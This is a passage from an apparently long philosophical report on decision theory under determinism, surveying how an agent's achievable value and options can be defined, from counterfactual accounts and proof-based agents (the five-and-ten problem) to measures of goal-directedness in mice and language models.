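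*Decision-making under determinism* adds a case that is awkward even for EDT. You have strong evidence for L and for a claim about the early universe, and together these entail that you will lower your arm. Lowering your arm signals that you accept both claims, and raising it signals that you deny that both are true. If you suppose that you raise your arm, the two claims can't both be true, so your signal is certain to be correct. If you suppose that you lower it, there is a small chance that your signal is wrong. Any theory that evaluates an act by supposing that you do it therefore recommends rejecting a pair of claims you have excellent reason to believe.

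### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the trouble isn't specific to Lewis's or Dorr's account. He considers every theory on which an act's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent does it. EDT and the main versions of CDT all have this form, but they differ in the kind of supposition they use.

Elga compares two decisions with the same two acts and the same probabilities. D is a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. H describes a past state of the world that, together with D, entails that you will raise your hand. In the first decision, you raise your hand to affirm D or lower it to deny D, and you care only about being right. The second decision is a version of Newcomb's problem in which you get a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for lowering your hand.

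A causalist wants to affirm D in the first decision and take the bonus in the second. Write P-raise and P-lower for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise or lower your hand. The causalist's two verdicts then require:

P-raise(D) ≤ P-raise(H) ≤ P-lower(H) ≤ P-lower(not D) < P-raise(D)

This is impossible, because it makes P-raise(D) less than itself. The steps are:

- If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true, so H is at least as probable as D.
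- Taking the bonus is right however large the prize is compared with it, so lowering your hand can't make H less probable.
- If you lower your hand and H is true, D must be false.
- Affirming D is the better bet, so you must be more likely to be right if you raise your hand than if you lower it.

Elga also shows that you can't hold both D and H fixed and still think a deterministic theory probable. D can't be more probable than H on the supposition that you raise your hand, or more probable than the falsehood of H on the supposition that you lower it. If neither probability may change with the act, D's probability can't exceed one half. This limits benchmarks as well as choices, because any single way of supposing acts the agent didn't do must let either the past or the laws vary with those acts.

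Elga surveys the possible responses. Evidentialists refuse the bonus, and someone who accepts Dorr's account can do the same, adding that an agent who cares so much about the distant past has strange values. Others, including James Joyce, argue that such cases aren't genuine decisions of the kind causal dominance reasoning was designed for. If they aren't decisions at all, they may have no best achievable result.

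### Leaving out impossible wins

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, describe how an agent can ignore outcomes that would break a law of nature. She first rules out each combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis that she knows would violate the laws. She then adjusts the probabilities of the remaining combinations for each act and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

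The main example is Simone, who is 99% sure of a claim about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that the claim and the laws of nature together entail that she won't bet. By the standard calculation, the bet is worth about $9,900. Once she excludes the impossible outcome in which she bets and wins, the bet is worth −$10, so she should refuse it.

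The same procedure leaves Suzie with −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem the procedure usually crosses nothing out, and she takes both boxes. Some causal decision theorists would rather accept Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson reply that this is wishful thinking, because Bet 1 can do well only if the laws differ from the actual ones.

But crossing out cells leaves only Bet 2 if P is true and only Bet 1 if P is false. Whichever bet Suzie takes, its payoff is the most she could have got in that state, so her regret, measured state by state, is zero. The rule favours Bet 2 only because it compares −$1 in one state with $1 in the other. The best achievable value therefore has to mean the highest adjusted expected utility, which is $1, and Bet 1 falls short of that by $2.

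The score also depends on when we apply the rule. In February, Ada doesn't know which of her options would involve a violation, so she crosses out neither. A bank that is certain of determinism and applies the rule in October crosses out pruning and gives her full marks. The bank therefore can't simply reuse the rule, though this isn't an objection to the rule itself, which Sandgren and Williamson offer as a guide to deliberation.

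Elga notes that the rule is not intended to deal with bets on the laws by itself. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests two solutions for such bets, one of which is to allow impossible worlds. We could then consider a world in which you bet against L while the past and the laws both stay as they are, even though these facts contradict each other. The best achievable result would sometimes occur only in a contradictory world, which makes it a strange standard for judging a choice.

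Kment is stricter and thinks an agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the distant past and the laws of nature. He defines an option's real value as the value of the outcome in all possible worlds where she takes it and those facts still hold. If those facts rule out an option, there are no such worlds and the option has no real value.

Ada can still deliberate, because Kment tells her to evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. For Suzie, assuming that Bet 1 is compatible with them means assuming that P is false, so the bet is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth $1. More generally, Kment's theory evaluates options as EDT does on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine the agent's act, and as CDT does on the assumption that they don't. An option's overall value is an average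 of these two values, with weights that depend on the agent's beliefs about whether the facts determine her act. Kment accepts that his theory departs from CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, so he has to restrict the principle that we should always prefer an option that is better in every state we can't affect.

This account explains well how an agent who believes in determinism could choose, but it offers little help in grading her choice afterwards. If determinism is true, leaving the trees unpruned was the only one of Ada's options that had a real value. That value, 60 tonnes, was therefore the highest real value among her options, so she gets a perfect score by that standard.

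### Keeping the laws and the past

Gallow rejects the last of his four claims. He thinks that if Ada had pruned, the laws would have held. He also thinks that if she had pruned, the initial conditions would have been the same. But he denies that we may combine these into a single claim about what would have happened.

Schwarz explains the method in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. We describe a situation with variables and with equations that show which variables causally determine which others. Suppose B is 1 if you bet that there is a violation of the laws, M is 1 if there is one, and W is 1 if you win. The equation is W = B × M. In fact you don't bet and there is no violation, so B and M are both 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we change B to 1 and leave M alone. W is still 0, so you would have lost. A similar equation gives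 the same result for a bet that the initial conditions were different.

Gallow requires that every combination of the variables' values in a model be possible. We therefore can't put the bet, the laws and the initial conditions into one model, because the actual laws and initial conditions together entail that you don't bet. So his theory doesn't tell us whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have stayed the same if you had bet.

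Gallow tests his account on simpler bets than Ahmed's. In one, you are certain that there are no violations. Bet a pays $10 if there are none and $0 otherwise, and bet b pays $1 if there are none and $11 otherwise. By Lewis's account, someone who took bet a and won $10 would have won $11 with bet b, because a miracle would have occurred. She therefore has a regret of $1, while someone who took bet b has none. Gallow's account is clearly a better way to score them. By his account, bet b would have paid the first person only $1, so she has no regret, and the second person missed out on $9.

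Ahmed's original bet is harder for Gallow. P depends on what the world was like in 10 million BC. Suppose someone takes Bet 2. If that distant past would have been the same had she chosen Bet 1, then P would still have been true and she would have won $10. Gallow's counterfactuals therefore seem to favor Bet 1 and to give her a regret of 9, as Lewis's do. They may let a causalist affirm D and take the bonus in Elga's two decisions, because someone who can't combine what would have been true has no complete supposition for the proof to apply to. But anyone who thinks that Suzie should obviously take Bet 2 still needs another theory.

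Schwarz raises eleven worries about the semantics. One is that two correct partial models of the world's causal structure should combine into a larger correct model. Another concerns bets. In a simplified version, one ticket pays $1 if there are no violations, and another pays $1 if the initial conditions were as you believe. On Gallow's theory, you should accept both. A third ticket pays whatever the first two would pay together, but the theory doesn't determine whether you should accept it, because no model contains all the variables.

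Schwarz also thinks the past can depend on the present if we describe the laws more vaguely. Suppose there are two similar sets of laws, and our variable records only that one of them is true. Under the actual laws, some event happened and you don't bet against it. Under the other laws, the same initial conditions lead to a history in which the event never happened and you do bet against it. The theory then implies that if you had bet that the event never happened, it wouldn't have happened.

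Schwarz also has a more technical worry about similarity. To keep violations independent of your bet, Gallow must deny that the actual world is always the only world most similar to itself, and Schwarz finds this denial hard to motivate. Gallow answers in the comments that his theory requires it, because otherwise we could invent a variable that takes a particular value only in the actual world, and every other variable would count as determining it.

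So 100 tonnes were achievable for Ada without any change in the laws or the initial conditions. This works for apples because we only need to know how pruning affects the harvest. It works less well if she cares about everything that happens, since there is no complete and consistent description of what would have been true. *Decision-making under determinism* had already raised the question of how an agent could assign a value to an incomplete or contradictory outcome.

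### Context and deliberation

McNamara thinks CDT goes wrong in these cases because it is not sensitive enough to context. Fred's two friends both said something true because each had different facts in mind. McNamara revises CDT so that the counterfactuals that matter to a choice depend on the context, and argues that the revised theory gives the right answer about both of Ahmed's bets.

He opens with a simpler offer. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it, and you lose $1 otherwise. Accepting is free money for anyone who is certain of determinism. But suppose you think it only 30% likely that you will accept. Standard CDT then values accepting at 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −$0.40, so it tells you to decline. If you do, it gives you a clean record as well, because with the past fixed you would have lost $1 by accepting. If we choose a context in which the past may vary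 with your act, you would have won $1, so you have a regret of 1. (The 30% and the scores are added.)

The achievable value therefore depends on which context we choose. This flexibility helps an agent trying to choose sensibly, but it is a problem for a bank that wants to compare two farmers. The bank needs a reason for its choice of context that doesn't depend on the grade it would like to give.

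Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by denying Elga's assumption that the agent brings the same probabilities to both decisions. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of what the agent will do. As the agent leans toward an option, the agent becomes more confident that the laws predicted it, and these new probabilities affect what CDT recommends next. The agent may come to expect to raise her hand in the bet on D but to lower it in the version of Newcomb's problem. She would then have different probabilities for H in the two cases, so we could no longer link Elga's inequalities into one chain.

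Different probabilities alone can't justify preferring to affirm D, however. If the agent holds H fixed while deciding whether to affirm D, the inequalities for that decision alone imply that affirming D is never strictly better than denying it. A causalist who wants to affirm D must also say what the agent should hold fixed in that decision.

If we accept Fusco's picture, the best expected result open to an agent changes while she makes up her mind. In an added example, the agent is certain of D, the prize for H is $1,000,000, and the bonus for lowering her hand is $1,000. While she thinks it 90% likely that she will raise her hand, she gives H a probability of 90%, and CDT values lowering it at $901,000. Once she is 90% confident that she will lower it, she gives H a probability of only 10%, and CDT values lowering it at $101,000. Although she has followed CDT's advice throughout, her best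 expected result has fallen by $800,000.

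## Alternatives defined by knowledge or by an algorithm

Until the agent in that example decides, she doesn't know what she will do, so both acts are open as far as she can tell, even if determinism is true. Several writers therefore define an agent's options by a description of the agent, such as what she knows, how her decision procedure works or what her decisions control. Ada can then have the option of pruning even in a deterministic world. But different descriptions of her give different sets of options, and so different achievable values.

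### What the agent has not ruled out

In early February, what Ada knows is consistent both with her pruning the trees and harvesting 100 tonnes and with her leaving them unpruned and harvesting 60. Chris_Leong uses the term "raw counterfactuals" for internally consistent alternatives to the actual world. If several of them fit what an agent knows, the agent can pick the one with the highest utility. The achievable value is then 100 tonnes, and Ada's share is 0.6 if she leaves the trees unpruned.

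On 20 February she notices that she has put the job off every winter, and becomes certain that she will do so again. She has now ruled out pruning, so the best remaining possibility is 60 tonnes and her share rises to 1, although nothing in the orchard has changed. If we count options this way, a farmer who is sure from the start that he will be lazy gets a share of 1 when he is. A gullible farmer's share can be too low. If he hasn't ruled out harvesting 1,000 tonnes by singing to his trees, his 60 tonnes give him a share of only 0.06. The share is no longer trivial, but it partly measures what people believe about themselves and their trees.

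Alternatives also depend on knowledge in this way under counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, there are only the agent's actual acts and observations, and the agent seems to have alternatives because it is uncertain what it will do. It can still choose by using material conditionals, "if" statements that are false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. In early February, Ada can infer from her knowledge of the soil that if she prunes, she will harvest 100 tonnes.

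By October, the bank knows that Ada didn't prune. The conditional is still true, but so is "if she pruned, she harvested 3 tonnes", because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false. So the bank can't use these conditionals to find the achievable value. It could use what Ada knew in early February, but then two farmers with identical trees and harvests could get different marks because one gave up on pruning sooner. In general, nonrealism makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another acted well, because the two know different things.

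Chris_Leong's own solution is to erase some of the knowledge. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where only one act fits the description, this means removing both the fact that the million is there and any information about what the agent will do. The agent then either sees the million and takes only that box, or sees an empty box and takes both for $1,000. The achievable value is $1,000,000, so the first kind of agent gets a share of 1 and the second a share of 0.001 (calculation added here).

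The bank can treat Ada the same way by forgetting that she left her trees unpruned while remembering her soil and the weather. This restores the 100 tonnes, whatever she believed on 20 February. It seems to be the best way to grade her based on knowledge, but the bank has to decide what to forget. If it also forgets the weather, the achievable value becomes an average over good and bad years.

Chris_Leong gives a case in which forgetting too much about how an agent decides leaves an option without a definite payoff. After the transparent boxes, agents who took one box can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and agents who took both can choose between nothing and $10 million. If we forget everything about how the agent decides and treat the later choice as random, taking both boxes yields an average of $5,001,000, by this report's calculation. If we remember that the agent prefers more money,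 it yields $10,001,000. Someone who takes one box and then $2,000 has a share of about 0.2 by the first figure and 0.1 by the second. Chris_Leong recommends evaluating a single policy that covers all three decisions, which gives the second figure.

Another proposal avoids inconsistency by changing more of the world. If a robot reads its own code and then turns left, the proposal says that it would have had different code if it had turned right, and so would have read something else. Ada's 100 tonnes would likewise belong to a version of her with a different character. But a robot that has always earned 10 by turning left would then have to imagine being programmed to turn right after the same history. Robots like that might exist mostly in strange worlds where turning right yields 100. The robot's achievable value would come from one of those worlds, so it might turn right in its own world,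 where that yields only 5.

### What a program can prove

An agent's ignorance of its next act need not come from ignorance of its own workings. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev describes a deterministic program that has its own complete code and still compares alternatives. It works as follows:

1. A payoff program calculates how much utility results. It does this by calling the agent, which is another program, and using the act that the agent returns. The agent can read the code of both programs.
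2. The agent searches for formal proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns act A, the payoff is U".
3. When the search ends, the agent returns the act for which it has proved the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, the payoff program calls the agent once to fill the opaque box and again to determine which boxes it takes. The agent can easily prove, without examining its own code, that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one box. Since the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same program, the achievable value is $1,000,000, as it was when we let the agent's disposition vary.

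The agent will return only one of the two acts, so one of its proofs starts from a false premise. This would be a problem if the agent could refute that premise, because anything would then follow from it. But if the agent's axioms are true, it can't prove, for example, that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars. It would act on that proof by taking both boxes and would get $1,000, so it would have proved something false.

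A commenter on Slepnev's post extends the argument. Suppose the agent could prove two different payoffs for an act it won't take. The contradiction would refute the premise that it takes that act, so it could prove any payoff for the act, including one higher than it expects from the act it does take. If its search were long enough to find that proof, it would take the other act, which contradicts the assumption that it won't. The agent can't use this reasoning to rule out an act in advance, because it would first have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. It can therefore know its code perfectly and still have two options to compare.

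The agent gets a full share of the achievable value if we calculate that value from the agent's own proofs. So does every program that follows these steps, because each one returns the act with the highest payoff it has proved. Only a program that proves one act better and then takes another can get a share below 1. The share then measures whether the agent followed its own reasoning, which may be poor.

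### The five-and-ten problem

A program can take $5 or $10. Suppose it first searches for a proof of the following statement, S: "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. This is a simplified version of a standard example, and the argument that the program takes $5 has five steps:

1. If there is a proof of S, the program will find it and take $5. (We assume that the search is long enough.)
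2. The first half of S is then true because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this by reading its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a formal system of this kind proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.
5. There is therefore a proof of S, and the program finds it and takes $5.

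Everything the program has proved is true. The program never tests its belief about the $10, because acting on that belief prevents it from doing so. Its proofs imply that its share is 1, although the table shows that its share is one half.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. In an example from the comments on Slepnev's post, one act yields 1,000 and another yields 5. The agent relies on a module that gives 99% probability to the claims that the first act yields 1 and the second yields 5. The agent takes the second act and gets 5, which makes both claims true, so scoring the module by how much probability it gives to false statements would not reveal the fault.

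Slepnev's own program avoids the trap in the simple case because it keeps searching until it has also found the easy proof that taking $10 yields $10. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version that avoids it by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returning the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome being considered. Here it starts with $10. It can't prove that taking $5 yields $10, because it would then take $5 and get only $5, contradicting the proof. It can prove that taking $10 yields $10, so it takes $10 and never considers the outcome of getting nothing. If the order were reversed, it would first reach the proof that taking $5 yields $5, and stop there.

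Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that the best-first search reliably finds the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. But this guarantee applies only when the procedure evaluates itself. In their counterexample, the search evaluates a program that always returns Low, and the policies High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that this program never returns Med, so we can also prove that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. The search may therefore pick Med as the best policy.

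The bank is in this position when it grades Ada in October, because it already knows what she did. If its list of outcomes included a harvest of 5,000 tonnes, it could prove that she would have harvested that much by pruning. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, adding an impossible outcome of 100 to the list would lower the share of achievable value that the program returning Low gets from 1/3 to 1/100. The argument from determinism gave everyone full marks, whereas proofs about an act that we know didn't happen can set the achievable value at the highest outcome on the list, even if that outcome is impossible.

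Chris_Leong's remedy for the five-and-ten problem is again to have the agent forget something, in this case that it maximises utility. If it remembers this, taking $10 is the only act that fits what it knows, so it has nothing to decide. It should instead think of itself only as something that takes $5 with probability p and $10 otherwise, so that it can compare the possible values of p without proving anything about itself.

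We can also grade a program from outside by replacing its output with each act in turn and running the payoff program. This gives the program that took $5 a share of one half. But it is difficult to find every place where the output affects the payoff. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a separate copy of an agent that takes both boxes. If we replace only the agent's choice, the opaque box stays empty, the achievable value is $1,000 and the agent's share is 1. If we also replace the copy's output, the achievable value is $1,000,000 and the agent's share is 0.001.

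Other people's beliefs about the agent raise a similar question. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person expects the program to predict her, so she writes 9. The program does predict her and writes 1. If we hold her number fixed, $1 is the most the program can get, so its share of the achievable value is 1. But she wrote 9 because of what she had heard about the program. If she had expected it to write 5 whatever she did, her best choice would have been to write 5 too. If we let her beliefs vary in this way, at least $5 was achievable and the program's share is at most 0.2.

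### What a decision would bring about

Options can also be defined in terms of the agent's psychology, without appealing to ignorance or proofs. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, accepts that in one sense of "can", determinism implies that we can do only what we actually do, but thinks that sense is irrelevant to decision theory. Whether a hiker turns left or right at a junction depends on what she believes and wants, and on how these lead her to a decision, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants.

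According to Schwarz, an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. A decision is available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. Without the reference to decisions, the definition would include things the agent can't do. For example, some variation in a person's beliefs would make her believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but she can't make herself believe this by deciding to.

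If Ada had cared more about the size of her crop, she would have decided to prune, and she would have harvested 100 tonnes. No change in Ben's wishes would have got him more than 10 tonnes from his plot. Their shares are 0.6 and 1, as with Moore's conditional account of "could", but the share now measures how well an agent used what its decisions control. Schwarz's definition also allows a clearer answer to the objection that Ada couldn't have chosen to prune, because it explains what makes a decision available. The definition still relies on facts about what would have happened, so it needs a theory of counterfactuals.

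Schwarz admits that "possible variation" is vague, and asks whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation for someone with severe arachnophobia. The answer to a similar question can change a grade. When Ada leaves her trees alone because she is terrified of ladders, her share is 0.6 if she could have wanted to climb one and 1 if she couldn't.

Schwarz also distinguishes the acts an agent can perform from the options she should compare. A walker finds a bush of blueberries but thinks they may be poisonous tutsan berries. She can eat a blueberry, but she can't choose that act under that description. With invented numbers, eating a blueberry is worth 4, eating a tutsan berry is worth −20 and walking on is worth 1. If she thinks the two kinds equally likely, eating a berry has an expected value of −8, so she sensibly walks on. Her share of the achievable value is 1 if the alternative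 to walking on is eating a berry from this bush, but 1/4 if it is eating a blueberry.

Even describing an option as "eating a berry" assumes too much, since something might stop the agent on the way to the bush. Schwarz proposes that an agent's options are internal control states, similar to the commands a robot sends to its motors. The robot doesn't need a description of each command. It learns from experience that, for example, one command moves it left 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it in place. The achievable value is then the highest expected value of any command. If a command might produce a perfect shot, the value of that shot is weighted by its probability, so a lucky result doesn't raise the benchmark.

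Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, also considers acts that may fail. If there is a 50% chance of a bus strike, someone without a car may be unable to get to the cinema. The expected value of *going* to the cinema leaves out this risk, because it covers only what happens if he goes. A natural fix is to evaluate trying to go instead, but Pollock points out that people can't always try. Someone who has just watched a wooden block burn to ashes can't try to paint it red, even if he was tricked and the block is safe in another room. What a person can try to do therefore depends partly on what he believes.

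Pollock proposes that the expected utility of an act A is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that one can try A)],

where EV is expected value and "do nothing" means taking none of the acts on the menu. He subtracts the value of doing nothing because of cases like the following. Someone gets $10 whatever he does. Act A would add another $10, but there is only a 50% chance that he will be able to try it. Act B would certainly add $1. If we multiply the totals by the chance of being able to try, A scores 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B scores 11. If we use only the extra money, A scores 5 and B scores 1, which is clearly the right order.

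The share of the best expected value that someone gets by choosing B also depends on where we put zero. By a calculation added here, B yields 1/5 (0.2) of the best expected gain but 11/15 (about 0.73) of the best expected total. Pollock's formula at least gives a reason to use the gain, because it counts only what the person's own act would add.

The philosopher Christian List defends alternatives at the level of agents rather than particles. A complete psychological description of Ada in January fits many arrangements of the particles in her brain and surroundings. If physics is deterministic, each arrangement has only one future, but some may lead to pruning and others not. Her psychological state is then compatible with both pruning and not pruning, so both are possible at that level. This makes 100 tonnes achievable without changing the laws, although we have to consider arrangements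 other than the actual one. But a very coarse description gives her too much credit or blame. For example, a description that leaves out the lottery draw is compatible with her buying the winning ticket. Like the other accounts, List's therefore needs some further test of control before we can use it to set the achievable value.

### What the modeller lets vary

An observer can also leave the agent's mind out altogether. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use causal influence diagrams, which divide the variables in a causal model into decisions, chance events and utilities. A policy gives the probability of each act for every observation the agent might make. The set of attainable expected utilities is

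att(U) = {u : some policy has expected utility u}.

In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right, then moves left or right. Finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best policy has an expected utility of 1 and the worst has −1, and mixing them gives any value in between. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, which by this report's calculation is a share of 0.6, or 0.8 on the range measure. Even if the mouse's brain is completely deterministic, the share is not trivial, because the modeller has removed whatever determines the mouse's movements and allowed any policy in its place.

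MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better we can predict the mouse's movements by assuming it is pursuing some goal than by guessing at random. This measure is 0.19 for the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time and 0.69 for one that always finds the cheese. It is also 0.69 for a mouse that always avoids the cheese, which is just as predictable. Unlike a share, the measure stays the same when we shift or rescale the utilities. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, the best policies scored lower for the intended goal as MacDermott and colleagues made the goal area larger, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. By contrast, each best policy's share would have been 1 throughout.

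The range of attainable values depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If she treats the mouse's movement as a chance event, only one value is attainable, and the mouse gets a full share however it moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is also highly sensitive to the choice of variables. If enough utility functions are allowed, every deterministic policy counts as fully directed at performing its own acts, much as every choice maximised the trivial utility function.

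In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so random movement is indistinguishable from the best policy. If the outcome has positive value, every policy gets all of the achievable value, even without determinism. They also ask whether a mouse that wants cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it must eat the cheese now. A modeller who counts only the piece in the maze will find a lower achievable value than one who includes a larger piece next door.

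Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that some of their difficult cases might be manageable if we first estimate what the agent is capable of. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does this by setting the upper end of the range to the best result achievable by policies with the same ability as the model. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using measurements that contain random errors. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height, then simulate the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size when choosing its blocks.

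In a made-up example, random choice gives an average tower of 15 cm, the model builds one of 17 cm, its measured ability would allow 18 cm, and a perfect builder would reach 19 cm. The model scores 2/3 relative to its own ability and 1/2 relative to perfection. The researchers found that most of the models they tested in early 2025 didn't fully use their abilities, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. But if combining several small tasks is itself a skill, a model that lacks it will seem unwilling to use its abilities when it can't combine them.

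*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about comparing an agent with an optimal policy, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary capability tests and also look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activations.

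### One act, several scores

Pollock's example of a paralysed finger shows how much the choice of options matters. A player can have $10 for wiggling her left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 for wiggling her right one. Her right finger is paralysed, and she isn't sure that it will recover in time. Suppose she thinks the chance is 30%. She chooses the left finger and gets $10, and the right finger turns out not to recover. The probabilities and the scores are added:

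| How we draw the options | Achievable value | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| Futures that the past and the laws allow | $10 | 1 |
| Wiggling either finger, since she has ruled out neither | $100 | 0.1 |
| Trying to wiggle either finger, valued by expectation | $30 | 0.33 |
| What a decision would in fact have brought about | $10 | 1 |
| Trying, in a model that lets her warm the finger first and so raise the chance to 60% | $60 | 0.17 |

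The second row uses the terms of the offer as stated. A program that could prove only that wiggling the right finger pays $100 would use the same figure. The first and fourth rows agree because the finger didn't recover. If it had, the fourth would give $100 and a share of 0.1, while the first would still give a share of 1.

The third row is the most reasonable for judging her decision, because she could have expected $30 from trying the right finger but settled for $10. The fourth is better if we want to know what her decision cost her, which was nothing. The last row is fair only if she could have thought of warming the finger and done it. We can't use the causal model to settle that, because the modeller has to decide it before drawing the model.
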